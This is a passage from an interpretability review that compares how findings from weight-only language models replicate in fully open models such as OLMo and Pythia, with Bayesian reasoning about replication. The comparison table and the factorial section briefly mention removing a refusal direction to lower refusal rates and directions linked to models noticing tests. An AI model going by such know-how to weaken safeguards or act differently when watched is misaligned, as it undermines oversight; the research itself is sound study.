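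The effect of random rewards also depends on the checkpoint. The largest average gain came 5 billion tokens into midtraining, at a point most researchers would never test. Shao and colleagues used released models, which have completed midtraining. Mao and colleagues' last midtraining checkpoint is closer to those models, and random rewards lowered its average accuracy even on easy problems.

Using too few runs could by itself hide the effect. At that last checkpoint, only 3 of 32 runs on ordinary problems gained more than ten points. If this is the true rate, a single run would miss the effect 91% of the time, and eight runs would all miss it about 45% of the time. The first eight runs did all miss it, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported a false null, much as patching too few heads did in Mistral.

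Researchers can just as easily read too much into the best run. If outcomes vary widely, the best of many runs will usually look impressive, and identifying it requires the correct answers. Choosing among eight runs supplies at most three bits of information about correctness, which the random rewards did not contain. The mean across runs is therefore a better measure of what random rewards do to a model, though the best run does show what the model can become. The two studies largely agree on the mean result for finished OLMo 2 models.

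The prompts also differed, and the experiments with random tokens show that removing an instruction can eliminate the effect. Researchers could separate these factors by training the released OLMo 2 base model on both sets of problems, with the same prompt format and at least 32 runs for each. They should run the same test on Qwen2.5-Math, because its gain on MATH-500 can only be measured against a disputed starting score.

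### What midtraining contributes

OLMo 3 also became more responsive to random rewards during midtraining. At the end of its pretraining, correct rewards took the 7B model above 90%, but none of the eight runs with random rewards gained more than ten points. After 4 billion tokens of midtraining, one run did. After 100 billion, four of the eight did, the best run reached 90%, and the mean rose from 30% to 48%. Large gains appeared later than in OLMo 2 but were more common at the last checkpoint.

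Other training data can give a different result. Mao and colleagues report that Clay and colleagues (2026) saw OLMo 3 get worse under random rewards, and that how it got worse depended on whether the prompts were broad or limited to mathematics. In SmolLM2 1.7B, which also has public checkpoints, correct rewards became effective late in training, but random rewards were still ineffective at the last checkpoint tested.

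Midtraining is therefore a good candidate for what makes a model respond to random rewards, but the experiments don't show which part of it is responsible. In OLMo 2, the midtraining data include problems from the GSM8K training set and synthetic problems in the same style, which closely resemble the arithmetic test. The rest of the data and the learning rate change at the same time. Because the recipe is public and the effect appears after only 5 billion tokens, researchers could repeat that stretch with and without the arithmetic problems, keep the learning rate the same, and then train both versions on random rewards.

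This might also help explain Qwen's gains. If Qwen2.5-Math had a late pretraining stage like Qwen3's, the data from that stage could have made it unusually responsive. It may also have memorized test problems. The gains on random tokens fit the pretraining explanation, and the completion test on MATH-500 fits memorization. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the original 21.4-point gain.

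## What agreement and disagreement show

Researchers have tested each finding in the table on at least one fully open model. The fourth column gives the highest level of replication they reached: behaviour, probe, intervention or circuit.

| Finding | First model | Open model | Strongest match | What the open data or checkpoints added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear maps for facts | GPT-J, then GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B | OLMo 7B | intervention | how often each fact occurs in the training text |
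| Periodic number features | GPT-2-XL | Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 2 | intervention in Pythia, mixed probe results in OLMo 2 | retraining on altered public text, which showed what makes remainders readable |
| Copying and retrieval heads | Llama 2 | OLMo 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B | intervention | signs that some concept heads began as ordinary induction heads |
| Refusal direction | 13 chat models | OLMo 2 1B | intervention | SFT as the likely source |
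| Directions for traits and tests | Qwen, Llama | OLMo 3, Apertus | intervention for traits, mainly probes for tests | a working trait direction after 0.22% of training |
| Detecting a planted concept | Claude, then Gemma 3 | OLMo 3.1 32B | behaviour | DPO as the stage where the ability appears |
| Truth directions and answers | LLaMA-2 | OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 | intervention | SFT acting at different prompt positions in the two models |
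| Gains from random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | OLMo 2 7B | behaviour, in some runs | greater sensitivity during midtraining |

None of these eight comparisons established that the models share a circuit, and two found a match only in behaviour. In all eight, the open model provided information about training that the weight-only model could not.

### How much one result should change an estimate

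Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in Llama, considers it equally likely to be general or recipe-specific, and tests for it in OLMo. Let q be the probability that OLMo has the mechanism even if it is recipe-specific, because the two recipes share the necessary ingredient. Let s be the probability that the test detects a mechanism that is present. Assume for now that a general mechanism is always present and that the test never gives a false positive. Bayes' rule then gives

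P(general | agreement) = s / (s + qs) = 1 / (1 + q)

P(general | null) = (1 − s) / [(1 − s) + (1 − qs)]

The values below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured q for any of the eight findings.

| q | s | Probability of general after agreement | After a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 1/3 | 0.6 | 75% | 33% |
| 2/3 | 0.9 | 60% | 20% |
| 2/3 | 0.6 | 60% | 40% |

When a cross-check finds agreement, the test's sensitivity cancels out, so the value of the result depends on how different the two recipes are. When the result is null, sensitivity matters a great deal. Researchers who want to rely on agreement should therefore look for a recipe that differs more, while those who want to rely on a null should first make the test more sensitive.

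The random-reward experiments give a rough idea of s. At OLMo 2's last midtraining checkpoint, eight runs would include a large gain only about 55% of the time. With q = 1/3, a null result from eight runs would lower the estimate from 50% to 36%, or to 6% if it came from 32 runs.

The final estimate also depends on the starting one. Trott argues that a mechanism is more likely to be general if it works on tokens directly and clearly helps to predict the next one. Induction heads fit this description because text often repeats, and copying it is an easy way to predict what follows. If a researcher starts at 80% instead of 50%, agreement with q = 1/3 raises the estimate to 92%, and a null with s = 0.6 lowers it only to 67%.

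### Tests that succeed without the mechanism

Harmfulness probes scored close to 1 on an untrained model, so the assumption of no false positives can fail badly. If f is the probability that a test succeeds when the mechanism is absent, the first formula becomes

P(general | agreement) = s / [s + qs + (1 − q)f]

With s = 0.9 and q = 1/3, the probability after agreement is 75% if f is 0, 59% if f is 0.5, and 50% if f is 0.9. When f is 0.9, the test succeeds equally often with and without the mechanism, so agreement provides no evidence.

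In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) looked for a difference in model activations between knowledge questions and reasoning questions. They used eight exam subjects of each kind, such as anatomy for knowledge and formal logic for reasoning, and tested their probes on subjects the probes had not been trained on. The five models were OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5.

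The probes scored between 0.78 and 0.81 in all five models (two fully open and three weight-only), on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. A classifier that used only the text of the questions did nearly as well. The activations improved the score by only 0.017 to 0.070, and none of these gains was statistically significant. The models may agree mainly because they received the same questions, although the study could have missed a moderate effect.

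### Nulls in models that may be too weak

A general mechanism may also be absent from the second model because that model is too weak to need it. Jacopin (2026) met this problem in *Planning or Improvisation?* when testing a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had reported that Claude represents possible rhyme words at the line break, before it writes the next line of verse. When they changed the features for those words there, Claude tended to end the line with a different word.

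Jacopin repeated the experiment on four weight-only models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Changing rhyme features had an effect only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, and never at the line break. The null result at the line break is weak evidence by itself, because the method could find only features that directly promote a rhyme word and would have missed a plan stored in another form.

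A second test avoided this weakness by copying all the activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break therefore seem to have little influence on the rhyme in these small models, however they might encode a plan.

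Jacopin calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation. The models are far smaller than Claude, and the base models rhymed only when the prompt included examples of verse. Jacopin cites Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges with size. Testing OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B would be informative because the two sizes have similar, published training recipes. If only the larger model used the line break, size would be a better explanation than Anthropic's training methods.

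### Why recipes are not independent

Agreement in several open models can provide strong evidence if their recipes are independent. If k of them all have the mechanism, the probability that it is general is

1 / (1 + qᵏ)

With q = 1/3, the estimate is 75% when one open model agrees, 90% when two do and 96% when three do. But if the second model is built much like the first, and so has an 80% chance of sharing any recipe-specific mechanism found there, its agreement raises the estimate only from 75% to 79%.

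Training data often overlaps between models. Walsh and colleagues took 3.71 trillion of OLMo 2's 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens from DCLM-Baseline, a public collection of filtered web pages. They used the same pretraining mixture as OLMoE, another open model, so agreement between OLMo 2 and OLMoE is little evidence that a finding holds for models trained on other kinds of text.

Developers also copy one another's designs. OLMo 2 raised its RoPE base from the 10,000 used in earlier OLMo models to 500,000, which matches Llama 3. Its 32B version uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Walsh and colleagues say Qwen3's use of it inspired the change. A mechanism that depends on either choice could appear in both kinds of release even if their training data had nothing in common.

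Training on text written by other models links model families in a less obvious way. Nearly all of the 10.7 billion tokens in the mathematics part of OLMo 2's midtraining pool are synthetic. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues built preference pairs by comparing their SFT model's answers with those of other language models. If OLMo 3 and another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers both mention being tested, they may both have learned to do so from those answers.

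Checkpoints can rule out some of these links. Previous-token heads in Pythia and trait directions in OLMo 3 both appear early in pretraining, so post-training on other models' answers doesn't weaken the evidence that these mechanisms are general. Shared web text and shared architecture could still explain them. Knowing when a mechanism forms can lower q in the formula, because it leaves fewer ingredients that could have produced the mechanism in both models.

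### Differences between runs of one recipe

Two models trained with the same recipe can also differ. In Trott's study of previous-token heads in Pythia, the curves showing the heads' rise over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size with different random seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

The match is less precise than these correlations suggest. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 but none in between, so heads that formed at steps 550 and 950 would appear to have formed at the same time. Trott also found small differences between model sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and attended more strongly to the preceding token.

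Position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Models of different sizes had little in common beyond a modest tendency for this head to be in the middle layers. When Trott scored the heads differently, the results for position also changed, but those for timing did not.

If a cross-check finds the same type of head in layer 12 of Qwen and layer 18 of OLMo, that doesn't show that their training recipes caused the difference. Two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds might differ as much. The point in training at which the head forms would be a better basis for comparison, but outsiders can compare it only between fully open models.

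More complex heads give similar results. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how Pythia distinguishes the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The researchers measured how well the distance between a word's two activation vectors matched people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The match improved sharply at about steps 1,000 and 2,000, after roughly 2 and 4 billion tokens. The final 14M model accounted for 15% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 52% for the 410M model.

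The heads they identified attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. Disabling these heads reduced performance, particularly in the 14M model. But heads in the 14M model often stopped working as expected when the team moved the informative word or changed its part of speech, while several heads in the 410M model still attended to it. Two heads can therefore look alike on one set of sentences but function differently on another, even when their models share the same training data.

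Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, note that the layers containing these word-meaning heads varied between seeds. They cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that the broad mechanism for a task stays the same across Pythia checkpoints and sizes while the components that carry it out change. Biderman, Khan and colleagues conclude that a claim about one numbered neuron is too specific to be a scientific result, and that researchers should describe mechanisms at a level that holds across runs.

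Seeds of this kind are hard to find for larger models. OLMo 3 and Apertus each have one main pretraining run, so a difference between OLMo 3 and Qwen could come from the recipe or from chance. The three midtraining runs behind OLMo 2 7B are a limited substitute. Comparing a mechanism across them would show how much it can vary by chance over the last 50 billion tokens, but the runs share the same pretraining, so the comparison would miss any variation from that stage.

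### When fully open models disagree

OLMo 3 and Apertus gave opposite results in another part of Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad's study. The two researchers measured how far apart knowledge and reasoning questions were in each model's activations with the ratio

R = |μ₁ − μ₀|² / (v₁ + v₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for the two kinds of question and v₁ and v₀ are the variances within each kind. They averaged R over all layers at seven OLMo 3 7B checkpoints and eleven Apertus 8B checkpoints, using the same ten exam subjects. The table compares the first and last checkpoints.

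| Model | Accuracy, knowledge | Accuracy, reasoning | Separation R | Linear probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 28.3% → 58.5% | 27.9% → 46.0% | 0.275 → 0.156 | 0.81 → 0.85 |
| Apertus 8B | 26.0% → 62.1% | 25.4% → 43.3% | 0.252 → 0.323 | 0.79 → 0.80 |

Both models improved by similar amounts, but R fell in OLMo 3 and rose in Apertus. A researcher who used only one model could have reported that the two kinds of question move closer together as a model learns, or that they move apart. The probe scores don't show this difference because they rose slightly in both models.

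Neither change was steady, and each comes from a single training run. The OLMo 3 checkpoints include midtraining and training on long documents, while those from Apertus cover only pretraining. Comparing only pretraining wouldn't solve this problem, since R had no consistent trend during that stage of OLMo 3. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad draw no general conclusion about training from the two models.

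Fully open models are more alike in the order in which they learn skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and LLM360 families on 91 short tasks. The LLM360 models include one trained mostly on ordinary language and another trained with more code. The tasks ranged from copying a word to combined operations, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. For each model, they recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy on a task passed a fixed threshold.

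The order of the tasks was similar in every pair of models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 and a range from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and arithmetic with several steps came late. (The team gives the number of pairs as 45, but nine models make only 36.)

The agreement depends on how the team defined learning a task. It disappeared when they counted a task as learned once a model reached a given share of its own best score. They also put all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its order, so two models that failed the same hard tasks would agree on those tasks without having learned them. The result still suggests that different recipes lead models to learn skills in a similar order. It does not show that the models use similar mechanisms, and the opposite trends in R are a reason not to assume that they do.

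### An answer format that suits only one model

A difference can also arise because a test suits one model better than the other. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same number. One source, an analyst, sometimes supported an estimate with impossible statistics, such as a claim that a survey of 2,400 accounts had measured customer retention to within 0.03 percentage points. Six models from four families usually gave such claims about as much weight as valid ones, even though most could spot the error in the survey claim when they saw it alone.

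The team then examined how the analyst's description of the method affected the answer in Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. They added noise to the description and restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the normal answer returned. In Qwen, the description had 7.7 times as much influence when the analyst disagreed with everyone else as when other sources agreed, but in OLMo it had only 3.4 times as much.

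To measure this, Pradhan and Goley made the models give an estimate without reasoning first. Qwen3 has a mode for this, but OLMo 3.1 Think does not, so they inserted an empty reasoning section, a format OLMo had not seen in training. They suggest that the unfamiliar format probably weakened the effect in OLMo, but they did not test this. They also traced OLMo on only one of the three topics they used for Qwen.

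The Instruct version of OLMo 3.1 answers without a reasoning section, so researchers could repeat the experiment on it with the topic used for Qwen. They could also give Qwen an unfamiliar format and see whether its ratio falls. The effect has the same direction in both models, but until researchers run these tests, the difference in its size provides little evidence about the models' recipes.

OLMo's checkpoints, unlike Qwen's, help show which training stage produced the weakness. On a scale where 1 means following the analyst completely, the weight the model gave to a claim differed by only 0.02 between valid and impossible statistics after SFT, and by 0.06 after the last round of RLVR. The weakness was already present after SFT, so preference training and reinforcement learning did not create it. It could come from pretraining or SFT, and the next step would be to test the base model.

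### Separating the base model from post-training

Released models already provide three parts of a factorial comparison, an experiment in which researchers vary two factors separately and together. The two factors here are the base model and the post-training.

| Base model | Tülu 3 post-training | Meta's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B Instruct | does not exist |

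The two models in the first row have the same pretraining, so a difference between them must come from post-training. In Lambert and colleagues' benchmarks, for example, Tülu 3 8B averaged 85.5 on six safety tests and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 75.2, but their mathematics scores were close (43.7 and 42.5). The safety gap was similar at 70B but almost disappeared at 405B (86.7 and 86.8). The effect of post-training can therefore depend on model size, even within one family of base models.

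The two models in the first column have similar post-training, so a difference between them probably comes from the base model. This comparison is less controlled because Walsh and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 procedure but used more preference pairs, several rounds of RLVR and data with more permissive licences. The base models also differ in data, tokenizer and normalization, so the comparison can show that the base model matters but not which part of it.

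The missing model is OLMo 2 with Meta's post-training, which nobody outside Meta can make because the company has not published its data. Without it, researchers can't tell whether pretraining and post-training act independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing the refusal direction lowers the refusal rate by 60 points in Llama Instruct, 40 in Tülu 3 and 30 in OLMo 2 Instruct. If the two factors are independent, Meta's post-training adds 20 points to the drop on either base, so the missing model's refusal rate would fall by 50 points. If Meta's post-training relies on something found only in Llama's pretraining, the drop could be much smaller.

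Du's work on truth directions used the Llama row of this table, and Goodfire combined Llama 3.1 with OLMo 3's preference data. Both used only part of the design, since neither also varied the post-training of an OLMo base.

Researchers could complete a different table by replacing Meta's post-training with that of OLMo 3, whose data are public. They would apply the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 procedures to the base models of both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with several seeds for each. This would show whether the effect of post-training depends on the base model, and therefore how risky it is to assume that an effect found on one base carries over to another, though it would not explain what Meta did.

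### The case for studying training

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* argues that researchers should study how training produces a mechanism as well as what a finished model does. It proposes three signs of progress, each harder than the last: predicting a property before training ends, changing the course of training when it goes wrong, and designing training to produce a chosen property. It adds that achieving any of these does not guarantee understanding, since a developer could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs.

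One of their examples shows why a mechanism that appears in many models may still explain behaviour poorly. Some neurons respond to only one class of output, so they once looked like a promising way to understand networks. Later work found that such neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) traced them to an early phase of training, after which they remain. Finding these neurons in another finished model would have confirmed that they were common, but not shown that they were unhelpful.

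The Pythia team tested whether models are more likely to memorize text that comes later in training and found no effect of order. Later studies with better methods did find an effect. Public data allowed other researchers to retest the question on the same models, though they did not prevent the original false null result.

The main objection is that fully open models are too few and unrepresentative. Trott accepts both points. Most models have no public seeds or checkpoints, and developers choose what to train for research or commercial reasons, so the available models are not a random sample of possible ones. He replies that this makes general claims hard to test but no less important. He also says a study needs checkpoints only if it concerns timing, and recommends training more open models under controlled conditions.

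The objection is strongest against claims that a mechanism is universal. If half of all possible recipes lacked a mechanism, four independent recipes would all have it one time in 16, and the real recipes aren't independent. The objection is weaker against experiments that change one ingredient. The pronoun experiment identified a cause of bias in Pythia, however unusual Pythia may be, but it doesn't show whether pronouns matter as much in Llama.

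Trott also considers whether using automated tools to examine each new model directly could make generalization unnecessary. This would help researchers find mechanisms, and *CircuitKIT* already takes only minutes on small models, but they would still need to explain why results differed between models. A few small models trained to differ in one respect, with several seeds each, would be more useful for explaining those differences than many finished models that differ in many ways at once. Pythia provides such a set for model size, but none of the eight comparisons includes one that varies data, normalization and post-training separately at the scale of OLMo or Llama.
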